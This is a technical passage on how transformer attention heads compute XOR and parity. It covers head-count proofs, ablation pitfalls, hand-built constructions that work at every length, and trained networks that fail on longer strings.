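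That competition depends on the score. If the score is $s$ instead of 1, the total is $2e^s/(e^s+2)$ when the bits differ and $2e^s/(2e^s+1)$ when they agree. For large $s$, these totals approach 2 and 1. At $s=0$, both are two thirds, so the network can't distinguish any of the inputs. For negative $s$, the total is larger when the bits agree. Equal attention makes this circuit fail, although it didn't change any of the four answers in the previous section's example, where a feed-forward layer did part of the computation.

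### What the surviving head looks like

Suppose a researcher ablates the ones head and leaves the threshold at 1. The head's outputs on the four inputs are 0, 0.576, 0.576 and 0.845, which average about 0.50.

| Replacement for the ones head | Total on 00 | Total on 01 and 10 | Total on 11 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 4 of 4 |
| Zero | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
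| Mean | 1.34 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 |

Under zero ablation, every total falls below the threshold, so the network always outputs 0 and accuracy drops to 50%. Under mean ablation, it outputs 1 whenever the string contains a 0, and accuracy is 75%. Resample ablation gives about 69% accuracy on average. Replacing a head's output with any constant leaves a one-head network with a shifted threshold, so by the proof above, accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

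The mean-ablated network looks like a detector of zeros, which fairly describes the surviving head. The role of the ablated ones head is much less clear from this experiment. Zero ablation breaks 01 and 10, which might suggest that the ones head is responsible for strings with different bits. Mean ablation breaks only 00, which contains no ones. On 00, the intact ones head outputs nothing, which keeps the total below the threshold. Mean ablation replaces that zero output with an average value, which pushes the total over the threshold.

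Each head produces a number that rises with the count of one token, and XOR appears only when the read-out compares the sum of the two numbers with a threshold, so neither head computes XOR, or half of it, by itself. A role assigned to a head by ablating it alone describes the network that remains, and may be a poor guide to what the head does in the full network. Here the QK and OV tables are a better guide to the heads' roles than the accuracy scores.

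### A circuit that splits the inputs into cases

Another two-head circuit computes XOR by using the first bit to decide whether to flip the second. A copying head outputs the second bit when the first bit is 0, and an inverting head outputs the opposite of the second bit when the first bit is 1. Position vectors let both heads distinguish the first bit from the second.

| Attended token | Copying head: score | Copying head: effect | Inverting head: score | Inverting head: effect |
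|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit, 0 | Very low | None | Very high | None |
| First bit, 1 | Very high | None | Very low | None |
| Second bit, 0 | 0 | Favours 0 | 0 | Favours 1 |
| Second bit, 1 | 0 | Favours 1 | 0 | Favours 0 |
| ? | Very low | None | Very low | None |

On the input 10, the copying head attends almost entirely to the first bit and adds nothing. The inverting head attends almost entirely to the second bit, a 0, and favours the answer 1.

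Ablating a single head in this circuit gives a result that is easy to interpret. Removing the inverting head leaves the answers to 00 and 01 unchanged and makes the two logits nearly equal on 10 and 11. Zero and mean ablation also agree, because the head's effects on 10 and 11 cancel in the average. The head can accurately be described as handling strings that begin with 1. Both circuits compute the same function with the same number of heads, so a researcher could not have predicted from their input-output behaviour that ablation would be informative for one and confusing for the other.

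### The dispute over skip-trigrams

The switch circuit is also relevant to a disagreement about how much the weight tables explain. Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only transformers as an ensemble of a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one, and several skip-trigram models. In a skip-trigram, written "A … B C", an earlier token A and the current token B change the probability that C comes next. The QK table gives the strength of the link between A and B, and the OV table gives the effect on C.

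The description can't be literally true, because two heads do compute XOR. If every earlier token made a fixed contribution to the logits, the decision at the question mark would be a constant plus a term for each bit, and the identity from the one-head proof would rule out XOR for any number of heads.

The literal reading of the tables fails for the switch circuit. The copying head contains the skip-trigram "second bit 0 … ? 0" and the inverting head contains "second bit 0 … ? 1", with equal scores, so read literally they cancel. The first bit determines which head attends to the second bit, even though it has no effect on the logits in either OV table. It does this through the softmax, since a token that gets more attention leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this dependence in a footnote, which says that attention is technically a function of all the earlier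 tokens.

We can keep skip-trigrams as the basic units if we add that they compete for attention. This account is complete, since the tables and the softmax formula together determine every output, but an individual entry no longer has a meaning of its own. A score of 0 for the second bit is high next to a very low score and negligible next to a very high one. Which comparisons matter depends on which tokens occur together, and the weights don't contain that information. For instance, a language model might have a head that raises the probability of related nouns in news articles, but in computer code attends to programming keywords and adds nothing to the output. Someone who read only its noun entries would expect it to raise the probability of related nouns in code too.

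One response is to explain a network only with reference to the data it processes. However, an explanation that fits a narrow set of inputs may fail on a wider one. Components that seem to do arithmetic when a researcher tests them only on arithmetic may do mostly other things in ordinary text. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. The switch circuit shows the same problem on a small scale. Ablating the inverting head changes nothing on strings that begin with 0, so a researcher who tested only those strings would call the head redundant, even though its tables show that it is not.

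For two-bit XOR, anyone can check the tables against all four inputs, so there is no need to choose between relying on the data and relying on the weights. That choice does arise for a language model, and the more cautious approach is probably to use the data to find out which interactions matter and the weights to work out what would happen if the data changed.

A related reason the switch circuit needs a second head is that a second bit of 0 must sometimes favour 0 and sometimes favour 1, but an OV table has only one row for it. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes the same limit for skip-trigrams in general. The OV circuit receives only the attended token, so a single head's OV circuit can't distinguish skip-trigrams that share that token.

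### As many heads as bits

The pattern continues for longer strings. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a one-layer attention-only network with a fixed query token needs exactly $k$ heads to compute the parity of $k$ bits.

Their lower bound generalizes the identity used for one head. With two heads and three bits, if the heads contribute $N_1/D_1$ and $N_2/D_2$, clearing the denominators gives

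$$F(x) = N_1(x)\,D_2(x) + N_2(x)\,D_1(x).$$

Each product in the expansion involves at most two of the three bits. For example, a function of $x_1$ times a function of $x_3$ has the same value on 001 and 011. These strings have opposite parities, so the two values cancel in a sum that adds the values on even strings and subtracts those on odd strings. For one head, this sum is $h(00)-h(01)-h(10)+h(11)=0$, the identity from the start of the section.

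To show that $k$ heads suffice, Rajaraman and colleagues build heads whose outputs depend only on $c$, the number of ones. Head $j$ gives each 0 a score of $\ln(j/k)$ and each 1 a score of $\ln(1+j/k)$, with a score for the question mark so low that its weight is negligible. The softmax denominator is then

$$(k-c)\frac{j}{k} + c\left(1+\frac{j}{k}\right) = c+j.$$

Let a positive total mean even parity. The OV part can make the numerator any expression of the form $\alpha_j+\beta_j c$, so the total is

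$$\Delta(c) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\alpha_j+\beta_j c}{c+j}.$$

Over a common denominator, the numerator is a polynomial of degree at most $k$, which can change sign up to $k$ times. Parity needs exactly $k$ changes as $c$ goes from 0 to $k$. The construction puts them halfway between whole numbers, which for two bits means

$$\Delta(c) = \frac{(c-\tfrac12)(c-\tfrac32)}{(c+1)(c+2)} = \frac{4.75+c}{c+1} - \frac{8.75}{c+2}.$$

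In the notation above, $\alpha_1=4.75$, $\beta_1=1$, $\alpha_2=-8.75$ and $\beta_2=0$. The first head contributes 4.75 when it attends fully to a 0 and 2.25 when it attends fully to a 1. The second head contributes −4.375 for a 0 and −2.1875 for a 1. Rajaraman and colleagues divide a constant equally between the heads, which changes the four coefficients but not the total.

| Number of ones | First head | Second head | Total | Parity |
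|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.750 | −4.375 | 0.375 | Even |
| 1 | 2.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 | Odd |
| 2 | 2.250 | −2.188 | 0.063 | Even |

Ablation gives different results again for a third XOR circuit. Its first head always favours "even" and its second always favours "odd", so zero ablation of either leaves a network that gives the same answer for every input and scores 50%. Mean ablation of the second head leaves 75% accuracy, but mean ablation of the first leaves 25%, which is worse than guessing. Ranking the heads by accuracy lost under mean ablation would put the first well ahead, even though the circuit needs both to compute XOR.

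The two outputs nearly cancel, and this gets worse quickly as the number of bits grows. For ten bits, the same formula adds terms as large as several hundred thousand, and the smallest total is about 0.00000003. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so it would lose this total completely. Other weights might leave a larger total, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training would find them. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that finite precision is always enough, but the number of digits their bound allows grows exponentially with the size of the task.

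Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads can compute any function of $n$ bits and that almost all such functions need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. Parity needs only $n$ heads, even though it has the highest possible average sensitivity.

### What a feed-forward layer changes

All these head counts assume a linear read-out. With a feed-forward layer after the attention, one head is enough for XOR, as the example in the previous section showed. Hsu points out that one head is enough for any fixed number of bits if the feed-forward layer can grow with that number. The head can average the bits, and the layer can use a separate unit for each possible number of 1s.

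Hsu's main theorem puts a price on having fewer heads. Suppose that the read-out is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most $p$, and that the layer has $h$ heads. To compute the parity of $n$ bits, it must satisfy

$$hp \ge \frac{n}{4}.$$

With 100 bits and five heads, for example, $p$ must be at least 5. The proof again counts polynomial degrees. When the last bit supplies the query, each head is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2 in the bits, so the whole layer is a ratio of degree at most $2hp$. Paturi and Saks proved that a ratio whose sign matches parity must have degree at least $n/2$. A linear read-out therefore needs at least $n/4$ heads. This bound is weaker than the exact count of Rajaraman and colleagues, but it also covers networks without a fixed query token.

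Ratios of polynomials approximate ReLU layers well. Hsu uses this to show that $h\,m^\ell$ must grow almost in proportion to $n$ for a ReLU network of width $m$ and fixed depth $\ell$, provided the weights are bounded and the margin between the two answers isn't too small. (GPT 5.5 derived this extension from a draft of the note.) So heads and feed-forward units can partly substitute for each other, but at least one has to grow, because Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no single one-layer transformer computes parity at every length.

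### Do trained heads cooperate?

The circuits so far are all hand-built. The closest trained counterpart comes from *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026), which studies a task called endpoint selection. The input consists of a pair of tokens, a selector (1 or 2) and a fixed query token, and the network must return the first or second token of the pair, depending on the selector. If the only pairs are (a, b) and (b, a), the task is equivalent to XOR. One bit is the order of the pair, the other is the selector, and the answer is "a" when the bits agree.

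Tesfaye and colleagues proved that one head can't solve the task when both orders occur, however large its vectors are. When every ordered pair of distinct tokens can occur, the best possible one-head network scores 75%, the same ceiling as for XOR. Their trained one-head networks scored between about 65% and 72%, while trained two-head networks got everything right. Training can therefore find two heads that together solve a task neither could solve alone, though we can't tell from the accuracy what each head does.

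The hand-built solution relies on the same competition for attention as the circuits above. Each head attends more to one of the two positions, and the selector contributes nothing to the output. When the selector is 2, its score in the second head is extremely low, which leaves more attention for the second position. The total weight across the two heads is then about 0.75 for the second position and 0.69 for the first, so the network returns the second token.

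Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, examined a trained two-head network. The task is a simplified form of indirect object identification. Given "John Mary John", the network must answer "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. A one-layer network with one head gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about one half. With two heads and the same number of parameters, the network reached 100% accuracy. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences of the six names, so this accuracy doesn't measure performance on new inputs.

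Adhikari compared each head's output with the embeddings of the two names. The first head's output was closest to their sum, and the second head's was closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the two outputs roughly doubles the correct name's embedding and cancels the other. The heads' roles overlap somewhat, since the second head's output also had a component along the sum. The division of roles also depended on position vectors. A network trained without them reached only about 70% accuracy, and its two heads had similar attention patterns.

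Adhikari concludes that one head can't both identify the right name and copy it. The XOR proof doesn't support that conclusion, because this task doesn't involve XOR. If each name had a separate vector for each position, a single head could attend equally to all three names, adding 1 to a name's logit for each appearance in the first two positions and subtracting 1 for an appearance in the third. The repeated name would get 0 and the other name would get +1. Adhikari's networks were more restricted because they added a name vector to a position vector, so the one-head result shows what training produced in a small network of that design. The two-head network is still an example of heads that learned different roles and produced the answer by adding their outputs.

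Extra heads don't always specialize like this. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) found that the heads of small transformers trained to count behaved as a pseudo-ensemble, all solving the same subtask.

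## Transformers built by hand to compute parity at any length

The circuits in the previous section work for a fixed number of bits, and a longer string needs a new network with more heads. A transformer that handles every length must keep the same weights while the number of possible counts of 1s grows. For some time researchers did not know whether such a transformer could exist, and the first theorems suggested that it might not.

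### What Hahn proved impossible

Those theorems come from Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). The stronger one concerns hard attention, in which each head gives all its weight to the position with the highest score (the earliest if several tie). Hahn proved that, for any such transformer and any fraction above 0, say 10%, one can fix at most that fraction of the bits in a long enough string so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others. Some free bit then has no effect on the output, but flipping it always changes the parity, so the transformer must make mistakes.

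Hahn's proof fixes some input bits to control where each head attends. A position's attention score depends on its bit, so each position has a highest possible score. If we set a position's bit to the value that gives this score, the head will never attend to a position whose highest possible score is lower. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the bits is enough to restrict every first-layer head this way. Each first-layer output then depends on only a few bits, so the layer can be merged into the embedding and the argument repeated for the next one. The proof holds for any precision, vector size or form of feed-forward layer. Hard attention can still check whether a string contains only ones, because a head needs to find just one zero to rule this out, whereas parity remains undetermined until every bit is fixed.

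Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention. If no score exceeds $A$ in size, no position can receive more than about $e^{2A}/n$ of the attention, so changing one bit changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but the network must give them nearly the same probabilities, so its cross-entropy (the average loss, here in bits) approaches that of guessing. This does not limit accuracy, since a probability of 0.5001 for the right answer still counts as correct. Hahn noted that proving limits on accuracy as strong as those for hard attention would have settled a major open problem in complexity theory.

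### A two-layer circuit

Chiang and Cholak showed that a softmax transformer can compute parity correctly at every length, though with very low confidence. They wrote down all the weights of a network with two layers and two heads per layer. If the string contains $c$ ones, the network marks position $c$ and then tests whether that position is odd.

The CLS token sits at position 0 and the bits follow from position 1. The length $n$ includes CLS, so a five-bit string has $n=6$. The residual stream has nine entries at each position. The first three record whether the token is 0, 1 or CLS, the fourth holds $i/n$ at position $i$, and the fifth is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The other four start at 0.

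One first-layer head attends equally to everything and writes $c/n$ and $1/n$ at every position. The feed-forward layer then computes three ReLU units,

$$\frac{\max(0,\,c-i-1)}{n},\qquad \frac{\max(0,\,c-i)}{n},\qquad \frac{\max(0,\,c-i+1)}{n},$$

and adds them with coefficients 1, −2 and 1. The result is $1/n$ at position $c$ and zero at every other position. This is the marker.

In the second layer, CLS attends to all positions through two heads. The odd head gives odd positions a score of $a$ and even positions a score of $-a$, for any positive constant $a$, and the even head does the reverse. The odd head adds the marker it reads to the last entry of the residual stream, and the even head subtracts it.

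| Head | QK role | OV role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, averaging head | Equal attention to all tokens | Writes $c/n$ from the ones and $1/n$ from CLS |
| Layer 1, other head | Irrelevant | Writes nothing |
| Layer 2, odd head | CLS favours odd positions, whatever their bits | Adds the marker |
| Layer 2, even head | CLS favours even positions, whatever their bits | Subtracts the marker |

On the string 11001, which has three ones, and with $a=1$, the values are as follows.

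| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | CLS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $i/n$ | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Alternating sign | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| $c/n$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| $1/n$ | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| First ReLU unit | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second ReLU unit | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
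| Third ReLU unit | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Marker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd head's attention | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
| Even head's attention | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 |

The string has three ones, so the marker is at position 3, where the bit happens to be 0. The odd head contributes 0.294 × 0.167 = 0.0489 and the even head contributes −0.040 × 0.167 = −0.0066. The output layer converts their total, 0.0423, into a probability of 0.511 that the parity is odd. If the last bit changes to 0, the marker moves to position 2, the total becomes −0.0423 and the probability falls to 0.489. If a string has no ones, the marker is on CLS, at position 0, which is even.

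A single marker also avoids a problem with the older feed-forward design by Rumelhart and colleagues, which adds odd-numbered units and subtracts even-numbered ones. Attention weights sum to 1, so when a sequence has more even positions than odd ones, the two groups get different weights and the terms no longer cancel. With one marker, the sign of the total still comes out right. (For odd $n$, the published appendix has a hyperbolic cosine in one formula where the algebra gives a hyperbolic sine. Both are positive, so the result stands.)

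Ablating the even head can give misleading results, even when all the weights are known. The head supplies a threshold that adjusts to the string's length. Setting its output to zero leaves only positive totals, so the network always answers "odd". Mean ablation instead replaces the output with −0.0278, its average over all five-bit strings. The totals are then 0.0212 for odd five-bit strings and −0.0212 for even ones, so every answer is correct and the head looks unnecessary at this length. With the same replacement on 19-bit strings, the network always answers "even" because the odd head outputs at most 0.0044.

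Mean ablation of the averaging head is easier to interpret. With $c/n$ fixed at 2.5/6, half the marker lands on position 2 and half on position 3, so the outputs of the second-layer heads cancel exactly.

### Why confidence shrinks, and the repair

When $n$ is even, the final number is

$$z = (-1)^{c+1}\,\frac{2\tanh a}{n^2}.$$

One factor of $1/n$ comes from the size of the marker and the other from the attention it receives. Increasing $a$ hardly helps, because $\tanh a$ never exceeds 1. Multiplying the output by a large constant only delays the decline. For 999 bits and $a=1$, the magnitude of $z$ is about 0.0000015. The network made no errors when Chiang and Cholak ran it on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its cross-entropy quickly approached 1 bit, the value for random guessing.

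Layer normalization can restore the confidence, since it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Chiang and Cholak first store the negative of every entry alongside it, so that the mean is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. They then add a layer that sets every entry to zero except $z$ and $-z$. In a vector with 18 entries, the standard deviation is then $|z|/3$, so normalization turns $z$ into +3 or −3 whatever its size. A fixed output weight can then make the cross-entropy as low as desired at every length.

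The repair depends on setting the small constant $\epsilon$ in layer normalization's denominator to zero. With the common value of 0.00001, layer normalization turns a $z$ of 0.0423 into 2.93, but a $z$ of 0.0000015 into only about 0.0005. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, a non-zero $\epsilon$ improved the cross-entropy, but it still rose towards 1 bit with length. This is consistent with Hahn's result, for which he assumes that each operation on a single position magnifies differences by at most a fixed factor. Layer normalization breaks that assumption only when $\epsilon$ is zero.

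### What later constructions removed

The two-layer circuit has fixed weights, but its position vectors depend on the length of the string. Position 3 has the value 0.5 in a five-bit string and 0.03 in a 99-bit one. In *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer removed this dependence, but their circuit has a third layer. A vector that depends only on $i$ can hold $1/i$, so they designed a head whose output encodes $1/c$ instead of $c/n$.

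The first layer supplies $\ln n$, where $n$ is now just the number of bits. In the second layer, a head gives each one a score of 0 and each zero a score of $\ln(\alpha/n)$, with $\alpha=0.01$. All the zeros together then have less weight than a single one, and the fraction of attention on ones is

$$\gamma=\frac{c}{c+(n-c)\,\alpha/n}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha/c-\alpha/n}\approx 1-\frac{\alpha}{c}+\frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

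Each position compares this number with its own $\alpha/i$, and the best match is at $i=c$. For the string 11001, the match scores after a small correction are −0.00001 at position 3, −0.0008 at position 4 and −0.0016 at position 2. The third layer multiplies the scores by a number that grows with the string's length, which puts almost all attention on position $c$, and copies the alternating sign stored there. A separate term handles strings with no ones. Kozachinskiy and Steifer set no limit on how fast the multiplier must grow. Every position also needs access to the whole string, which rules out causal masking, the standard arrangement in language models, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

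Kozachinskiy and colleagues credit *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of methods for writing algorithms into transformer weights, with a two-layer construction that works with causal masking. The construction needs a special start token but no position vectors, and it relies on layer normalization with $\epsilon=0$ and on average-hard attention. In average-hard attention, positions tied for the highest score share the weight equally, so a head with equal scores can average the bits. Hahn's result doesn't rule this out, because it covers heads that pick one position even when several tie.

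A lookup method in the *Cookbook* shows what the other assumption buys. Given $c/n$ and $1/n$, layer normalization removes the common factor $1/n$ and leaves a vector that depends only on $c$. The score between this vector and the one for position $i$ is

$$\frac{4(ci+1)}{\sqrt{(c^2+1)(i^2+1)}},$$

which is largest at $i=c$. For $c=3$ it is 4 at position 3, 3.99 at position 4 and 3.96 at position 2. Hard attention selects position 3 however narrow the lead, but softmax would spread its weight over all three.

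Kozachinskiy and colleagues then removed all these assumptions together, using four layers. Only the last position has to gather information, so causal masking makes no difference, and that position's own index supplies $n$. One layer computes $\gamma$ much as before, but ten times larger. The next uses $\gamma$ as an exponent: a head gives position $i$ a weight proportional to $i^\gamma$ and averages the values $i^{10}$. The result is close to

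$$n^{10}\,\frac{\gamma+1}{\gamma+11},$$

which contains the same information about $c$ on a vastly larger scale. Another layer builds its attention scores from this number. The score at position $c$ exceeds all others by an amount of order $n^6$, enough for ordinary softmax to pick it out.

These three steps work only if $c$ is at least 1 and at most a small fraction of $n$. An extra first layer guarantees this by splitting the input into a fixed, even number of strings. Each string keeps the input bits at regularly spaced positions, has zeros elsewhere, and gets one extra 1. Separate heads find the parities of these strings in parallel, and the final feed-forward layer combines them. The extra 1s don't affect the answer because there is an even number of them.

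| Construction | Layers | Attention | Position vectors | Layer normalization | Causal masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Softmax | Depend on length | Only for confidence | No |
| *A completely uniform transformer for parity* | 3 | Softmax | Independent of length, no growth limit | None | No |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | Hard | Start token only | Required, $\epsilon=0$ | Yes |
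| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Softmax | Independent of length, polynomial growth | None | Yes |

The four-layer network also stays confident on long strings without layer normalization. Yang and colleagues point out that Hahn's bound assumes bounded position vectors, and this network's are unbounded. They contain tenth powers of the position, which reach $10^{30}$ at position 1,000. Polynomial growth is an improvement on having no limit, but numbers this large are unlikely to appear in a network trained in the usual way.

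### Why one layer is not enough

All of these constructions have at least two layers, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved is the minimum. Earlier techniques for showing that one layer is too few did not work for parity. One of them divides the input between two people and measures how many bits they must communicate to find the answer. It fails for parity because a single bit is enough, however long the string.

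Their proof uses average sensitivity instead. In a one-layer transformer, only attention at the last position affects the answer. The proof fixes the last bit, which also fixes the query, and treats the bit's two possible values separately. Each entry of each head's output is then a ratio of two linear functions of the remaining bits, as in the head-count proofs.

After the heads, the network does a calculation of fixed size, consisting of a matrix, a ReLU layer and a comparison of logits. Kozachinskiy and colleagues write it as a logical formula about real numbers, with variables for the intermediate results. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, any such formula is equivalent to one without those variables, made up of polynomial equations and inequalities. The signs of these polynomials on the input bits therefore determine the output, and the number and degree of the polynomials depend on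 the network but not on the input length $n$.

Flipping a bit can change the output only if it changes at least one of these signs. A theorem by Kane (2014) limits how often that happens: the sign of a polynomial of fixed degree has average sensitivity at most $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$. Adding up a fixed number of such bounds gives

$$\text{average sensitivity}\;\le\; C\sqrt{n}\,(\log n)^{C'}$$

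for constants $C$ and $C'$ that depend on the network. Parity has average sensitivity $n$, which eventually exceeds any bound of this form. The position vectors may be any functions of $i$ and $n$, since they affect only the coefficients of the polynomials. Apart from the logarithms, the bound can't be improved, because one layer computes majority, whose average sensitivity is already about $\sqrt n$.

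The lower bound is compatible with the result that $k$ heads suffice for $k$ bits, because Rajaraman and colleagues build a different network for each $k$, whereas the bound applies to a single network used at every length. More heads mean more polynomials or higher degrees, which increase the constants in the bound, so at length $k$ it no longer excludes a network with $k$ heads. The theorem also doesn't give the length at which a particular network will fail, so a one-layer transformer that computes parity perfectly on all 20-bit strings would not contradict it.

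### Hypotheses for trained networks

Hand-built constructions give researchers specific predictions to test in a trained network. If a network used Chiang and Cholak's circuit, its first layer would have a head that attends almost equally to all positions and a feed-forward value that peaks at position $c$, regardless of the bit there. In the second layer, attention would depend on whether a position is odd or even. Copying the averaging head's output at every position from a run on 11000 into a run on 11001 should move the peak from position 3 to position 2 and reverse the answer. A network might instead use an internal value that follows $1/c$, as in the later constructions. Adding zeros to a string would distinguish the two, since this lowers $c/n$ but leaves $1/c$ unchanged.

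A hand-built transformer that computes parity is no evidence that training will find the same weights. Chiang and Cholak couldn't get a transformer with the same layers, heads and position vectors as their construction to learn parity, and the construction itself fails if one crucial weight changes slightly.

Training may be more likely to find a construction that doesn't need an exact count. The *Cookbook* gives a two-layer design for checking whether brackets balance. Its first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one over the string so far, and a feed-forward layer flags any negative average. The second layer averages the flags. The check needs only the sign of the balance, or whether it is zero, and dividing by the length changes neither. Yang and colleagues say that trained transformers learn to simulate this algorithm, citing a 2020 study by Bhattamishra,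 Ahuja and Goyal, who trained transformers on bracket strings.

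## Networks trained on full parity

Ordinary transformers trained on parity usually answer correctly at the lengths in their training data but fail on longer strings. The four-layer network by Kozachinskiy and colleagues is correct at every length, so suitable weights exist. The difficulty is finding them by training.

### Short strings and long ones

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) ran an early systematic test in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*. They trained small transformers, with up to four layers and four heads, on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 bits, each containing an even number of ones. At each position, the network had to predict which symbols could come next, including an end-of-string symbol. Either bit can always follow, but the string can end only if the number of ones so far is even, so the task amounts to giving the parity of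 every prefix.

A string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was correct. The five best transformer configurations averaged 68.7% on the trained lengths and 0.0% on longer strings of up to 100 bits. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, scored 100% on both. Because the scoring is strict, the 0.0% may understate how many individual predictions were correct. A network that got the first 50 predictions right on a 60-bit string and guessed the last ten would pass, on average, once in 1,024 attempts.

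Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that a causally masked transformer without position vectors can't compute parity even on very short strings, although parity ignores the order of the bits. If the input is all ones, every position starts with the same vector. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the output never changes along the string, whereas the parity of the prefixes alternates. (The construction by Yang and colleagues escapes this argument because its start token differs from the ones.)

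Chiang and Cholak also failed to train a transformer to compute parity, both with the layers, heads and position vectors of their hand-built circuit and with many other settings. To see why, they started from the hand-built weights and varied only the weight with which the averaging head writes the fraction of ones. The correct value is 1, and the loss oscillated rapidly on either side of it. On a string with 50 ones, a weight of 1.02 moves the circuit's marker from position 50 to position 51 and reverses the answer. A weight of 1.04 moves it to position 52, and the answer is correct again. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, and when the loss oscillates this way, the slope gives little indication of where the correct value lies.

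Later experiments had more success on short strings. Hahn and Rofin trained wider two-layer networks that computed parity at single fixed lengths of up to 30 bits. Some runs failed, however, and much longer strings were infeasible. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a GPT-style model with a fixed training budget reliably learned a 16-bit parity feature from 8,000 examples. More varied training data slowed learning substantially.

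Generalizing to longer strings remains a problem. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, trained a transformer to 100% accuracy on strings of 1 to 20 bits, but it scored 56.4% on strings of 21 to 40 bits. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) used parity as a test case for this reason, describing a suitable task as "mechanistically easy but practically hard".

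### The counting shortcut

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) propose an explanation for this pattern. They treat parity as an automaton with one bit of memory, which flips when the input is 1 and otherwise stays the same. A transformer could imitate the automaton directly with one layer per token. They use "shortcut" to mean a solution that reproduces the automaton's states with far fewer layers than tokens.

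For parity, the shortcut needs only one layer. Attention sums the bits in each prefix (or averages them, which is equivalent once the position is known), and the feed-forward layer stores which sums are even. The feed-forward layer needs more units as the maximum length grows, unless its units use a periodic function such as a sine. The shortcut is therefore compatible with the proof that no single one-layer transformer computes parity at every length.

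Suppose that training covers strings with zero to four ones, and that the feed-forward layer receives the count $c$ itself. Four ReLU units can store the table:

$$f(c)=\max(0,c)-2\max(0,c-1)+2\max(0,c-2)-2\max(0,c-3).$$

The network answers "odd" when $f(c)$ exceeds 0.5.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(c)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
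| Answer | Even | Odd | Even | Odd | Even | Even | Even | Even | Even |
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The function $f$ is linear beyond its last bend at $c=3$, and the network outputs "even" for every larger count. Any finite ReLU layer eventually gives the same answer for all larger counts, because its output is linear beyond the last bend. More training on the same counts would not help, since $f$ already fits them exactly.

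If the feed-forward layer stores answers by the fraction of ones, changing the input length can also cause errors at counts of ones seen in training, because the same fraction can correspond to a different parity at the new length.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks of 1 to 16 layers to output the parity of every prefix of random 100-bit strings. Training used at most a million of the $2^{100}$ possible strings, so the networks could not have memorized the task. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings from the same distribution. However, training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued.

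The errors fit the counting hypothesis. Accuracy dropped when the share of ones differed between the training and test strings, and Liu and colleagues traced this to counts that were rare in training. Even a million random 100-bit strings will most likely include none with more than 75 ones. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting positions during training, so that the network had seen all the position vectors used in the test, helped but did not remove the problem. An LSTM had perfect accuracy in all these tests.

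These results are evidence against a running XOR, which should not fail just because the number of ones is unusual. They are weaker evidence for a lookup table, since other procedures that depend on the count could also fail at rare counts. Liu and colleagues offer the shortcut only as a possible explanation of the errors.

### What researchers have seen inside

As of December 2026, no published work appears to give a head-by-head account of an ordinary transformer trained on full parity. The available observations concern related tasks or properties of the whole network.

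Liu and colleagues found a head with uniform attention, as the counting shortcut requires, but the network was trained on a different automaton, one that moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end. They say they did not attempt a full mechanistic investigation and could interpret only a small number of simple models.

Bhattamishra and colleagues examined networks trained to check two kinds of brackets. Attention was uniform, and the head's output had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, divided by the length. Training can therefore find the counting part of the shortcut. They also trained networks to tell even lengths from odd ones in strings of a single repeated symbol. When the position vectors were trainable, they came to resemble an alternating sign, the pattern that Chiang and Cholak put into their circuit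 by hand. Those networks scored 100% at the trained lengths and 0% beyond them, where the position vectors had received no training.

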